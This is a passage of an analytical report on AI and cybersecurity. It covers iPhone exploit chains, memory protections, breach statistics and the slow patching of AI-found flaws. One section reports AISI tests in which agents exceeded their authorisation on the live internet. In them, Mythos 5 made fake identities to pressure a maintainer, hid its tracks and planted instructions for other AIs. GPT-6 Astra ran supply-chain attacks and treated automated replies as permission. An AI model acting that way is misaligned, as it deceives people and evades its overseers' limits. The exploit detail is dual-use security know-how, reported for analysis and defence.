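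From the source code, Carlini and colleagues might have wrongly assumed that a standard protection would stop anyone from exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. Only Mythos Preview's working exploit showed them that the protection didn't cover the function containing the flaw. Mythos Preview also carried out a way of exploiting a V8 flaw that Lee and another expert had previously discussed and rejected as too complicated to work reliably.

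Several minor flaws can also add up to a serious one. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview had combined low-severity bugs into high-severity attacks. A defender who rates each bug separately would give them all low priority.

Mozilla avoids much of this problem by fixing dangerous kinds of memory error without waiting for proof. For defenders who have to choose what to fix first, Lee and Brumley suggest ranking flaws by how far up the ladder a model can get, so that a flaw that gives some control of memory comes ahead of one that only causes a crash. This is safer than waiting for a finished exploit, but the ranking still depends on how strong the model is. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory for only 13 of the 41 flaws, or 22 with reminders, though all 41 can be exploited if OpenAI's score for Astra is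 right.

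## Why do attacks on the best-defended phones and browsers still succeed?

Attackers still get into iPhones, Android phones and the Chrome browser, even though the makers have fuzzed and reviewed their code for years and kept adding layers of protection. If heavy searching could close a platform to attackers, we would expect to see it on these platforms first. The attackers usually use exploit chains, and the researchers who caught two of these chains have published detailed accounts. Both chains predate the large AI searches of 2026, so they show what got past fuzzers and human experts, but not what would get past Mythos Preview.

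### Operation Triangulation

Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), researchers at the security company Kaspersky, call this the most sophisticated chain they have ever seen. It worked on iPhones up to iOS 16.2, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. A press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024) says that the attack went on for over four years and reached dozens if not thousands of iPhones, many of them belonging to Kaspersky's own employees. It used four zero-days:

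1. The attackers sent an iMessage attachment, which the phone processed without showing anything. A flaw in the code for handling fonts let them run their own instructions. The faulty code carried out a font instruction that only Apple used and that Apple had never documented. It had been there since the early 1990s.
2. A flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, let them read and change all of the phone's memory.
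3. On newer iPhones even this doesn't give full control, because the hardware protects the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory. The attackers got round the protection by writing to hidden controls in the graphics processor.
4. They then opened an invisible web page that checked whether the phone belonged to the right person. If it did, a flaw in the Safari browser started a second attack, which reused the kernel and hardware flaws and installed the spyware.

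Apple could in principle have found three of these flaws by scanning its own source code. Outsiders could have looked for two of them, since Apple publishes the source of the kernel and of Safari's engine.

The hardware flaw is different because no scan of the phone's software could have led to the hidden controls if none of that software used them. Larin searched the files that list the phone's hardware, Apple's public source code, the kernel and the graphics processor's own software, and found no mention of the controls. Larin and colleagues guess that they were meant for testing or debugging, or that Apple included them by mistake, and don't know how the attackers learned to use them. A defender would probably have needed the chip's design files to find them. Once Apple knew about the controls, it could fix the problem in software by adding their addresses to a list that the kernel checks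 before granting access.

### DarkSword

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a newer exploit chain, which Google first saw in November 2025. It worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7, and victims only had to open a web page. One group lured people in Saudi Arabia with a fake Snapchat site. Google linked attacks in Turkey and Malaysia to PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware company. A suspected Russian espionage group planted the chain on Ukrainian websites.

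DarkSword's developers used six flaws, though an attack on any one phone needed only five of them:

| Where the flaw was | What the attackers gained | Used before a patch existed? |
|---|---|---|
| Safari's JavaScript engine (two flaws, for different versions of iOS 18) | Control of memory in the process that draws the page | One of the two |
| The system's program loader | A way past pointer authentication, in which the chip checks that nobody has tampered with certain addresses | Yes |
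| ANGLE, a graphics library from Google | Control of Safari's graphics process, which has more rights | Yes |
| The kernel's memory management | Control of a media service with more rights still | No |
| The kernel's file system code | Full control of the phone | No |

The source code of all these components is public, so anyone with a good scanner could have searched for all six flaws, but it is less clear whether a scanner would have found them. The ANGLE flaw came from a missing check on the values in a graphics command, a kind of mistake AI models often find. The file system flaw depended on the timing of two operations. In Yang and colleagues' test, no model with an ordinary harness found more than six of the ten flaws of this kind.

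DarkSword also shows how fragile a chain can be. Apple fixed both kernel flaws in iOS 26.1 and in a matching update for iOS 18. After that, the chain couldn't finish on an updated phone, even though Apple hadn't yet fixed the three zero-days. Earlier, though, when Apple fixed the older JavaScript flaw in iOS 18.6, the developers replaced it with the newer one and kept the rest of the chain.

DarkSword's developers also avoided one of the iPhone's protections. iOS blocks programs that Apple hasn't approved, even if the attacker controls the kernel, and attackers normally need another flaw to get past this block. DarkSword didn't need one because its developers wrote every stage in JavaScript, which the phone already runs.

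### Spare flaws for every layer

Attackers can keep replacing flaws only if they have spares. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) gives a rare look at such a supply. Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits, which its developers arranged into five complete chains for iPhones running iOS 13, from September 2019, to iOS 17.2.1, from December 2023:

| Layer | Exploits in the kit |
|---|---|
| Safari's engine | 5 |
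| Pointer authentication | 5 |
| Browser sandbox | 2 |
| Kernel | 6 |
| Protection of the kernel's memory | 5 |

The five Safari exploits cover every version in that range. Each time an Apple update closed one flaw, the next exploit in the kit worked on the new version. The developers may have written some of the exploits after Apple patched the flaws, for use on phones that hadn't been updated, so this coverage doesn't prove that they always had a working zero-day.

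Coruna exploits two of the flaws that attackers used in Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky (2026) concluded from the code that the same author wrote the kernel exploits for both. According to Kaspersky, the kit contains five kernel exploits that share a framework. One is an updated version of the Triangulation exploit, and the author developed two of the others after Triangulation became public. So when researchers exposed the first attack, its developers lost some flaws but kept the tools for exploiting new ones.

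Suppose a phone has three layers with ten flaws each, and an attacker needs one flaw in every layer. To stop the attacker, defenders must remove all ten flaws from at least one layer. If they remove each flaw with probability 0.7, they clear a given layer with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.03. Each layer therefore keeps at least one flaw about 97 per cent of the time, and the attacker has a flaw to use in all three layers with probability 0.97^3, or about 92 per cent.

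| Chance of removing each flaw | Average number left, of 30 | A given layer keeps at least one | All three layers keep at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9 | 97% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 65% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 40% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 10% | 0.1% |

Removing 70 per cent of the flaws barely reduces this attacker's chance of success, but removing more helps the defenders a lot. Requiring the attacker to get through all three layers also helps. At a 90 per cent removal rate, the attacker has the flaws it needs 28 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent if any one of the 30 flaws were enough.

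These figures assume independence, meaning that whether defenders remove one flaw has no bearing on whether they remove another. In practice it usually does, and the result can change enormously even if defenders still remove 90 per cent of flaws on average:

- Each layer has nine flaws that the defenders always find and one that their model can't recognise. All three layers then keep a flaw every time, so the figure rises from 28 per cent to 100.
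- The defenders' search of a layer either removes everything, nine times out of ten, or fails completely. If failures in different layers have nothing to do with each other, all three layers keep a flaw only 0.1 per cent of the time.
- The search fails in the same all-or-nothing way, but one faulty harness spoils it for all three layers at once. The figure is then 10 per cent.

A leading model attacking software that models nearly as capable have patched may be closest to the first case. It still has to find the remaining flaw in each layer and make the three exploits work together.

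### Zero-days that attackers used in 2025

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted the zero-days that Google knows attackers used before a patch was available. It counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023.

| Target | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems for computers and phones | 31 | 39 |
| Phone operating systems alone | 9 | 15 |
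| Business software and equipment | 36 | 43 |
| Security and networking products alone | not given | 21 |
| Browsers | not given | under 10% of the total |
| All targets | 78 | 90 |

Browsers made up a much larger share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take the decline as a sign that hardening works, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, so researchers may simply be detecting fewer browser attacks.

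The rise in phone zero-days is also hard to interpret. Several of the exploit chains that researchers caught in 2025 used three or more flaws each, and researchers recovered more of each chain than in earlier years. If better protection forces attackers to use three flaws where one used to be enough, the count rises even when the number of attacks stays the same. The count also includes only flaws that were detected and published, so it may exclude those used by the best attackers. Charrier and colleagues believe it understates attacks on devices such as routers and firewalls, because most of them can't run software that detects intruders.

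The count ends in December 2025, so the 2026 figures will be the first that could show whether AI scanning is working.

The 2025 cases show that when a browser's own code gets harder to attack, attackers turn to the software and hardware beneath it. All of the browser sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues examined relied on the operating system or the hardware, and none relied on a general flaw in the sandbox. On Android, one chain started with a flaw in Chrome, continued with one in a graphics library from the chip maker Qualcomm, and finished with one in the driver for the graphics chip. Removing every sandbox flaw from Chrome's own code would not have stopped this chain. In a similar case with another company's graphics library, Google changed ANGLE, Chrome's graphics translation layer, to reject the dangerous sequence of commands before it reached the faulty code.

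Some attackers don't need to chain flaws together. Samsung phones had a service that automatically scanned new pictures, using an image library that ran without a sandbox of its own. A single flaw in the library could give attackers access to all of a phone's photos and videos. Charrier and colleagues describe the flaw as "both powerful and quite shallow", and researchers have since found several more in the same component. Google hasn't confirmed that anyone used this flaw before the patch, but attackers did use two other zero-days that work under the same conditions. A cheap model running over every file should be good at finding shallow flaws in unprotected code, so defenders could probably fix many of them.

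### Making flaws useless

Attackers can swap one memory error for another because most memory errors let them do similar things. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a protection built into the iPhone 17 that is meant to end this. The phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program can use the block only if it presents the right tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so if a program writes past the end of one block, the tag won't match and the phone can stop the program. The phone also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, so an outdated reference no longer works. The system also groups memory by purpose, which makes it harder for attackers to overwrite one kind of data with another.

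Apple tested its own design, using an in-house team of attackers who tried to break it for five years. The team tried to rebuild six real exploit chains that others had used against Apple's devices, but couldn't get any of them to work on the new system, even by swapping in new flaws. The developers of those chains hadn't had to deal with this protection, so Apple also tried more recent flaws that it thought were most likely to survive. A few kinds do survive, such as a write that damages neighboring data within the same block of memory, but Apple says these are extremely rare and hardly ever lead to a complete attack.

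The security company Calif built what it believes is the first public exploit of its kind to survive the protection. The exploit let an ordinary user take full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Calif found the two flaws on 25 April 2026 and had a working exploit by 1 May. Mythos Preview helped find the flaws quickly because they were of familiar types. Getting past a new protection was harder for the model to do alone, so Calif relied on its human experts for that part.

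Both flaws were in open-source parts of macOS that connect the computer to file servers, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, so a scan of the source code could have found them. Apple has since fixed both. The exploit also required the attacker to already have an account on the Mac, so it is much more limited than a chain like Triangulation, which started with a message from a stranger.

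Apple had promised only to make attacks much harder and more expensive, and one bypass doesn't refute that. Suppose that, in the three-layer example, defenders remove 70 per cent of the flaws and a new protection makes 90 per cent of the rest unusable. If the protection covers all three layers, the chance that every layer still has a usable flaw falls from 92 per cent to about 2 per cent. Defenders would have to remove 97 per cent of all the flaws to get the same result by searching alone. If the protection covers only one layer, the chance is still about 25 per cent.

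Apple introduced an earlier protection, pointer authentication, in 2018, and the developers of Coruna had five ways round it. The new protection only helps against memory errors, which made up about 35 per cent of the zero-days in Google's count. According to Apple, it also requires an A19 or M5 chip or later, so older devices don't have it.

Freezing prototypes in Firefox was a smaller change of the same kind, and it stopped the AI models that tried to escape the sandbox by that route. The models failed even though Mozilla let them rewrite the code of the sandboxed process, as if an attacker had already taken it over. Mozilla doesn't say how many attempts the models made, and the same searches found other ways out of the sandbox.

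### Rare, expensive and aimed at few people

These chains still work, but the defences may have protected nearly everybody by making break-ins so expensive. Apple writes that nobody has ever carried out a successful, widespread malware attack on iPhones. The only system-wide attacks it sees come from mercenary spyware, whose makers spend millions of dollars to reach a very small number of people.

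Google's count of zero-days exploited in 2025 gives some support for this. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that Google could name a likely user for 42 of the 90, and that it attributed 18 of those to commercial surveillance companies or their customers. Attackers also have a reason to choose few targets, because each additional victim makes discovery more likely. The people behind Triangulation lost four zero-days after they attacked the phones of security researchers.

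The best evidence against Apple's claim is Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit that Google reported on only after Apple had made the claim. In February 2025, a surveillance company's customer was using parts of the kit in narrowly targeted attacks. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had placed it on Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China put it on a large number of fake finance sites, where it attacked iPhones in any country and searched them for cryptocurrency. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that there is a second-hand market in exploits. But the kit didn't work on the latest version of iOS, and it stopped running if the owner had switched on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with stricter protection. So the expensive exploits did reach ordinary people, but only those with out-of-date phones.

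High cost also deters some attackers less than others. A government can afford to spend a few million dollars to break into one important official's phone. And the cost may fall, since Calif's small team, with the help of a leading model, needed only about five days to get past a protection that Apple had spent five years building.

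## What can attackers use that a scan of source code does not see?

An attacker who can log in with an employee's password doesn't need an exploit chain. The login page checks the password and lets the attacker in, just as its developers intended, so no search of its code would turn up a mistake. Even if near-peer models removed every flaw from every program's source code, attackers would still have these ways in:

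| Way in | Why a source scan misses it | What defence would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords and login tokens | The login code works correctly | Passkeys, tokens that expire quickly, alerts about unusual logins |
| Deceived staff | The mistake is a person's | Strict rules for resetting passwords and approving code |
| Wrong settings and excess permissions | Each customer chooses these after the developers have finished | Attacking a copy of the running system, removing rights that nobody needs |
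| Tampered dependencies and build systems | The harmful code arrives in somebody else's package, or after the scan | Checking every new version, building the program twice and comparing |
| Closed firmware and abandoned devices | The owner has no source code, and the maker may no longer fix anything | Analysing the program as shipped, replacing or disconnecting the device |
| Hardware side channels | The chip leaks secrets while running correct code | Chip updates, keeping secrets on separate machines |
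| Interactions between systems that are each correct alone | A scan usually covers one system at a time | Testing the whole arrangement |

### How these attacks work

After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a token, a string of characters that saves the user from typing the password again for every page. Anyone who copies the token can act as that user. Passkeys are a good defence against stolen passwords, because the user's device uses a secret key to answer a one-time challenge from the website. The key works only for the real site's address, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. But a passkey can't protect a token that malware copies after login, and it helps little if the company's help desk will reset the account for a stranger.

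*M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report on break-ins published by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, describes criminals who phoned help desks, posed as employees, and asked for new passwords or changes to the second login step. Another group phoned employees and persuaded them to give an attacker-controlled version of a business application permission to read the company's data.

Dependencies are packages of other people's code that a program includes. A scan of a package last month does not cover the version released today. An attacker can also tamper with the build system, the machines that turn source code into the finished product, and leave the source clean. Developers can catch this by having two parties build the program separately and checking that the files match. Mandiant investigated an attack that came through a large public collection of JavaScript packages. The malware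 checked whether the victim had AI command-line tools installed and, if so, gave those tools a ready-made prompt to search the computer for configuration files. It also looked for developers' tokens and copied any it found to a public web page.

Side channels leak information through physical effects such as timing. In Spectre, the best-known case, the source code has no error. The program checks that a request stays within a table before reading the entry. To save time, the processor reads the entry before the check has finished. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the read still leaves traces in its fast memory. An attacker can then recover the secret data by timing later reads.

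The oauth2-proxy flaw, in which one server accepted the answer to a health check as a successful login, came from two systems that each worked as designed. Mandiant describes a larger example, in which spies it links to China got into network appliances that can't run intrusion-detection software and probably captured logins there. The spies used these logins to enter the system that manages a company's virtual machines, where they copied the machines that held the company's passwords and login services. They then read the secrets from the copies without switching them on, so no security software could run on the copies and raise an alarm. Copying a virtual machine is an ordinary feature, and a defender would have needed an alert on the copying itself.

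### How real break-ins begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the US telecoms company, gives the other widely used count:

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant | Mandiant, cloud systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials (passwords, tokens and so on) | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Deception | 22% | 17% | 38% |

In Verizon's data, deception includes phishing (16 per cent) and pretexting (6 per cent), in which the attacker builds trust with an invented story. In Mandiant's data, it includes phishing by phone (11 per cent) and by email (6 per cent). Most of Mandiant's remaining cases began with a compromised website, an insider, a supplier or a foothold left by another group.

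Verizon and Mandiant count different things. Verizon pools data from almost a hundred contributors and counts confirmed breaches, in which somebody unauthorised obtained data. Its shares are based on 19,905 breaches and exclude accidents and misuse by insiders. Mandiant counts its own 2025 investigations where it could identify the attacker's first step. It classes a break-in as an exploit only if the flaw has a number in the public CVE catalogue, so a flaw in a website that a company built itself may fall under "other". Its stolen credentials category typically includes cases where the first sign of trouble is a valid login, and attackers may have obtained some of those passwords through an earlier deception.

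The ranking of causes also depends on how they are grouped. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited flaws have overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. But Verizon's figures for credentials and deception add up to 35 per cent, so grouping them puts flaws second again. Sophos (2026), a security company, does group them and finds that these identity-related causes dominate its own cases.

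Attackers can also misuse credentials after getting in another way. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers misused credentials at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, three times the share that began that way. So defenders can stop some attacks either by fixing the software flaw or by protecting the passwords attackers would use next.

According to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, 73 per cent of ransomware victims had suffered a credential leak or an infection with password-stealing malware in the year before the attack. This is weaker evidence because small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, so we would expect most victims to have had one whether or not it led to the attack.

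Making flaws easier to find could raise or lower these shares. If attackers benefit first and break-ins through flaws double while other break-ins stay the same, the share Verizon attributes to flaws rises from 31 to 47 per cent. If defenders benefit and break-ins through flaws halve, that share falls to 18 per cent. The share for credentials and deception would then rise from 35 to 41 per cent, even with no more victims than before. Attackers who can no longer find flaws might also switch to these methods.

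Neither set of figures covers the large AI searches of 2026. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the recent rise in exploited flaws more to slow patching than to AI. The figures also mostly describe criminals after money, who can pick the easiest victims, but an AI that needed to take over one particular system would have to use whatever worked there.

### What AI agents have done by these routes

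In July 2026, AI agents tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving the people who ran it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks to find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't cover what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

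In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 looked up a project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept its malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

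AISI found no harm, and unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face that month, these agents never escaped their sandbox. But AISI noticed only on the fourth day, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. It concedes that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attack, with no reliable technical barrier as a backup.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). Some agents built on what others had left, so the runs weren't independent, and the gap between the models is less certain than these percentages suggest.

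In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, meaning attacks on software that others depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. These tests were simulated, again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an attack in which Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts, then chose a piece of outside software and wrote malicious code for it. Astra then submitted harmless contributions to earn trust and posted supportive comments from fake accounts until the simulated reviewer approved the code.

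Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to allow only the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI warns that the models may have realised they were in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

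These percentages combine willingness and skill. A model that tries the attack in 30 per cent of runs and nearly always succeeds gets about the same score as one that always tries and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. So we can't conclude that Astra is nearly five times as good at supply-chain attacks as Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to exceed its authority. Both results could be right, because AISI set a hard hacking task and told the model that earlier attempts had failed. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* still fairly criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the less favourable outside findings.

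### Does the capability margin matter more here than in code?

The stronger model's advantage probably matters less for getting a first foothold in a large organisation. Suppose an attacker sends a convincing message to each of 1,000 employees, and a weaker model has a 0.5 per cent chance of fooling each one, while a stronger model has a 2 per cent chance. If the employees react independently, the weaker model fools at least one of them 99 per cent of the time, so the stronger model can barely improve on that. If only ten people hold the access the attacker needs, the chance of fooling at least one is 5 per cent for the weaker model and 18 per cent for the stronger one, so the advantage matters much more.

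Some defences also work equally well against either model. A fake website can't steal a user's passkey, however persuasive the message that led the user there. If an employee's account can't reach the payroll system, fooling that employee doesn't give an attacker access to it, though the attacker may still find a way to gain more rights.

The stronger model's lead seems largest at that later stage. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with well-protected administrator accounts and no deliberately planted way in. The attacker starts with no login and has to obtain a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11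 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI was already testing Sol in July, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so a lead of months can take attackers from never getting in to always getting in. But the test made things easier for the attackers in several ways. No human or AI team was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. AISI had built the network with a specialist security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the design, so even experts trying to build a hardened network can get a setting wrong.

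Defenders also lose some of the advantage they have with source code. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, one update protects every Firefox user who installs it. But every company has its own settings, accounts and combination of systems, and these keep changing, so each company has to search for its own weaknesses. Mozilla's use of a near-peer model doesn't protect a hospital that has left a storage folder open to the public.

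Many organisations also take a long time to fix such errors. In Verizon's data on outside suppliers, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and wrong permissions. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An error that only the leading model can find today may therefore still be there when an open-weight model can find it too, so how soon defenders fix these errors matters more than who has the best model.

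### Defensive AI for settings and accounts

Defenders can point the same kind of agent at their own systems. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI's staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a test copy of their own research platform. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and tried three methods:

- Reading the source code, including the code that sets up the cloud systems. This produced the most reports labelled high or critical, but many were less serious than the model claimed or impossible to exploit. It was the easiest method to start and ended up taking the most human time, because only experienced engineers could sort the reports.
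- Letting an agent loose in the running test system. It found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data, by combining five separate steps. One model did this for under £150.
- Having a security researcher direct the model and approve each action. This found the same weakness.

AISI's engineers could follow the five-step path once they saw it, but doubted that a routine review would have found it. Every model found something worth fixing, so defenders with a weaker model would still have benefited. Only the most capable models combined several flaws into a longer attack, which fits the results on Zero Energy. But defenders with a weaker model could still stop such an attack by finding and fixing any one of the flaws it relies on.

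One of AISI's alarms, a basic commercial system, detected nothing. A more advanced one flagged unexpected network traffic and the agent's repeated attempts to take on other identities.

The most useful steps for protecting accounts need little AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy results includes passkeys, better protection for administrator accounts and constant monitoring for intruders. The NCSC admits that none of this advice is new. AI could help by checking who has access to what and by reading login records faster than people can, but it can't make a company remove access rights its managers want to keep.

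### Programs without source code

Most commercial software reaches customers as a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Turning source code into a binary usually removes the programmers' comments and many of the names that explain what each part does. Working out how a program works from its binary, called reverse engineering, used to take experts a long time. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI estimates that a human expert could need about 12 hours.

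AISI chose this one task for a test, so we can't infer from it how well the model would cope with a whole operating system. We can't infer that from AISI's average scores either, because its tasks also cover web attacks, cryptography and other skills. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level pass rates of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 for Mythos Preview, 52.4 for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 for Opus 4.7.

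In Irregular's tests on real products, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days, some in mobile systems, that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. These tests are closer to what an attacker would do with closed software, though commercial products often contain open-source parts that a model can read in full.

Keeping source code secret was never a complete defence. The three flaws that Mandiant most often found exploited in its 2025 investigations were zero-days in business products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, which do not publish those products' source code. As models get better at reading binaries, secrecy will protect such products even less. But their makers can still give a model the original code, with its names and comments, while an attacker's model has to reconstruct it from the binary. This advantage could make up for the maker having a somewhat weaker model, as long as the maker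 is still looking for flaws.

No maker is checking abandoned devices for flaws. The owner of an old router or factory controller could have an AI search its firmware, the software built into the device, and might well learn that it is unsafe. But without the source code or a maker to issue updates, the owner usually can't fix it. The NCSC advises taking old systems offline if nobody can properly scan, patch or monitor them.

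## How quickly do found flaws become fixed systems?

A flaw can stay open for months after somebody finds it, even in a product that its maker still supports. One example is the certificate flaw that Mythos Preview found in the encryption library wolfSSL, which would let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. To close a flaw like this, people have to get through several steps:

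1. Confirm it. Somebody reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and checks that there isn't already a fix.
2. Report it privately to the library's maintainers.
3. Fix it. The maintainers write a correction and check that it breaks nothing else.
4. Release a new version of the library.
5. Adopt it. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Each manufacturer has to build the new version into its own software and release that too.
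6. Install it on each device.

wolfSSL's maintainers had patched the flaw by May 2026, but an attacker can still use it on any device that hasn't had the update. A better model finds flaws faster, which does nothing by itself to speed up these six steps.

### Thousands of reports, hundreds of patches

Project Glasswing is the best public record of how long the early steps take. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview before other companies had anything similar. In roughly the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic didn't report in its update how many of those the partners fixed.

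Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and here outsiders can follow the repairs. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first totals to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has updated them since:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
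| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The first delay is in confirming the flaws. Six outside security firms try to reproduce them for Anthropic, and by November they had reviewed 6,376, about one in six of the suspected flaws. They confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that on 8 October Anthropic had put the totals at over 29,000 suspected flaws and about 6,000 reviewed. Less than four weeks later, the models had found up to 9,000 more suspected flaws, while the firms had reviewed only a few hundred more.

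Even confirmed flaws are often not reported right away. Of the 6,009 flaws that the firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers as reviewed reports. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, often because they had asked for all its findings.

Maintainers then need time to patch the flaws. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. That average is probably too low, because the project was still new and the average could only include flaws already patched. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60 per cent of the reports still had no patch more than five months later. Some will never need one, because they were duplicates, false alarms or bugs that the maintainers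 don't consider worth fixing.

Companies that fix their own code can be much faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to read an outsider's report. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks.

### Is Glasswing failing?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, thinks the results are poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed flaws, only 15 more than in September. These numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger doesn't match the totals on Anthropic's dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 421 patches on the dashboard in September,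 and the dashboard listed 629 in November, so maintainers have been patching roughly 100 flaws a month since May. Garrity has also found 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue that credit Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger is missing many fixes.

He also misreads the count of duplicate findings, which rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. He takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. His September article offers better evidence for his worry, because in it he found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

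He is right that repairs are falling behind. At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports open in November, if every report needed a patch and no new ones arrived.

In October Anthropic started a free service, OSS Scanner, that sends the model's findings straight to maintainers who sign up. This removes the wait for outside review but leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves, and the amount of work varies by project. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one wrong. An OpenSSL engineer called the reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better. By November, however, curl's developers had rejected 19 of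 34 reports and confirmed six as low severity, with nine not yet assessed. Several AI scanners had already searched curl, so probably few real flaws were left, which would make false alarms a larger share of the reports.

Maintainers also can't rely on Claude's severity ratings to decide what to fix first. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

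### More fixes from large companies

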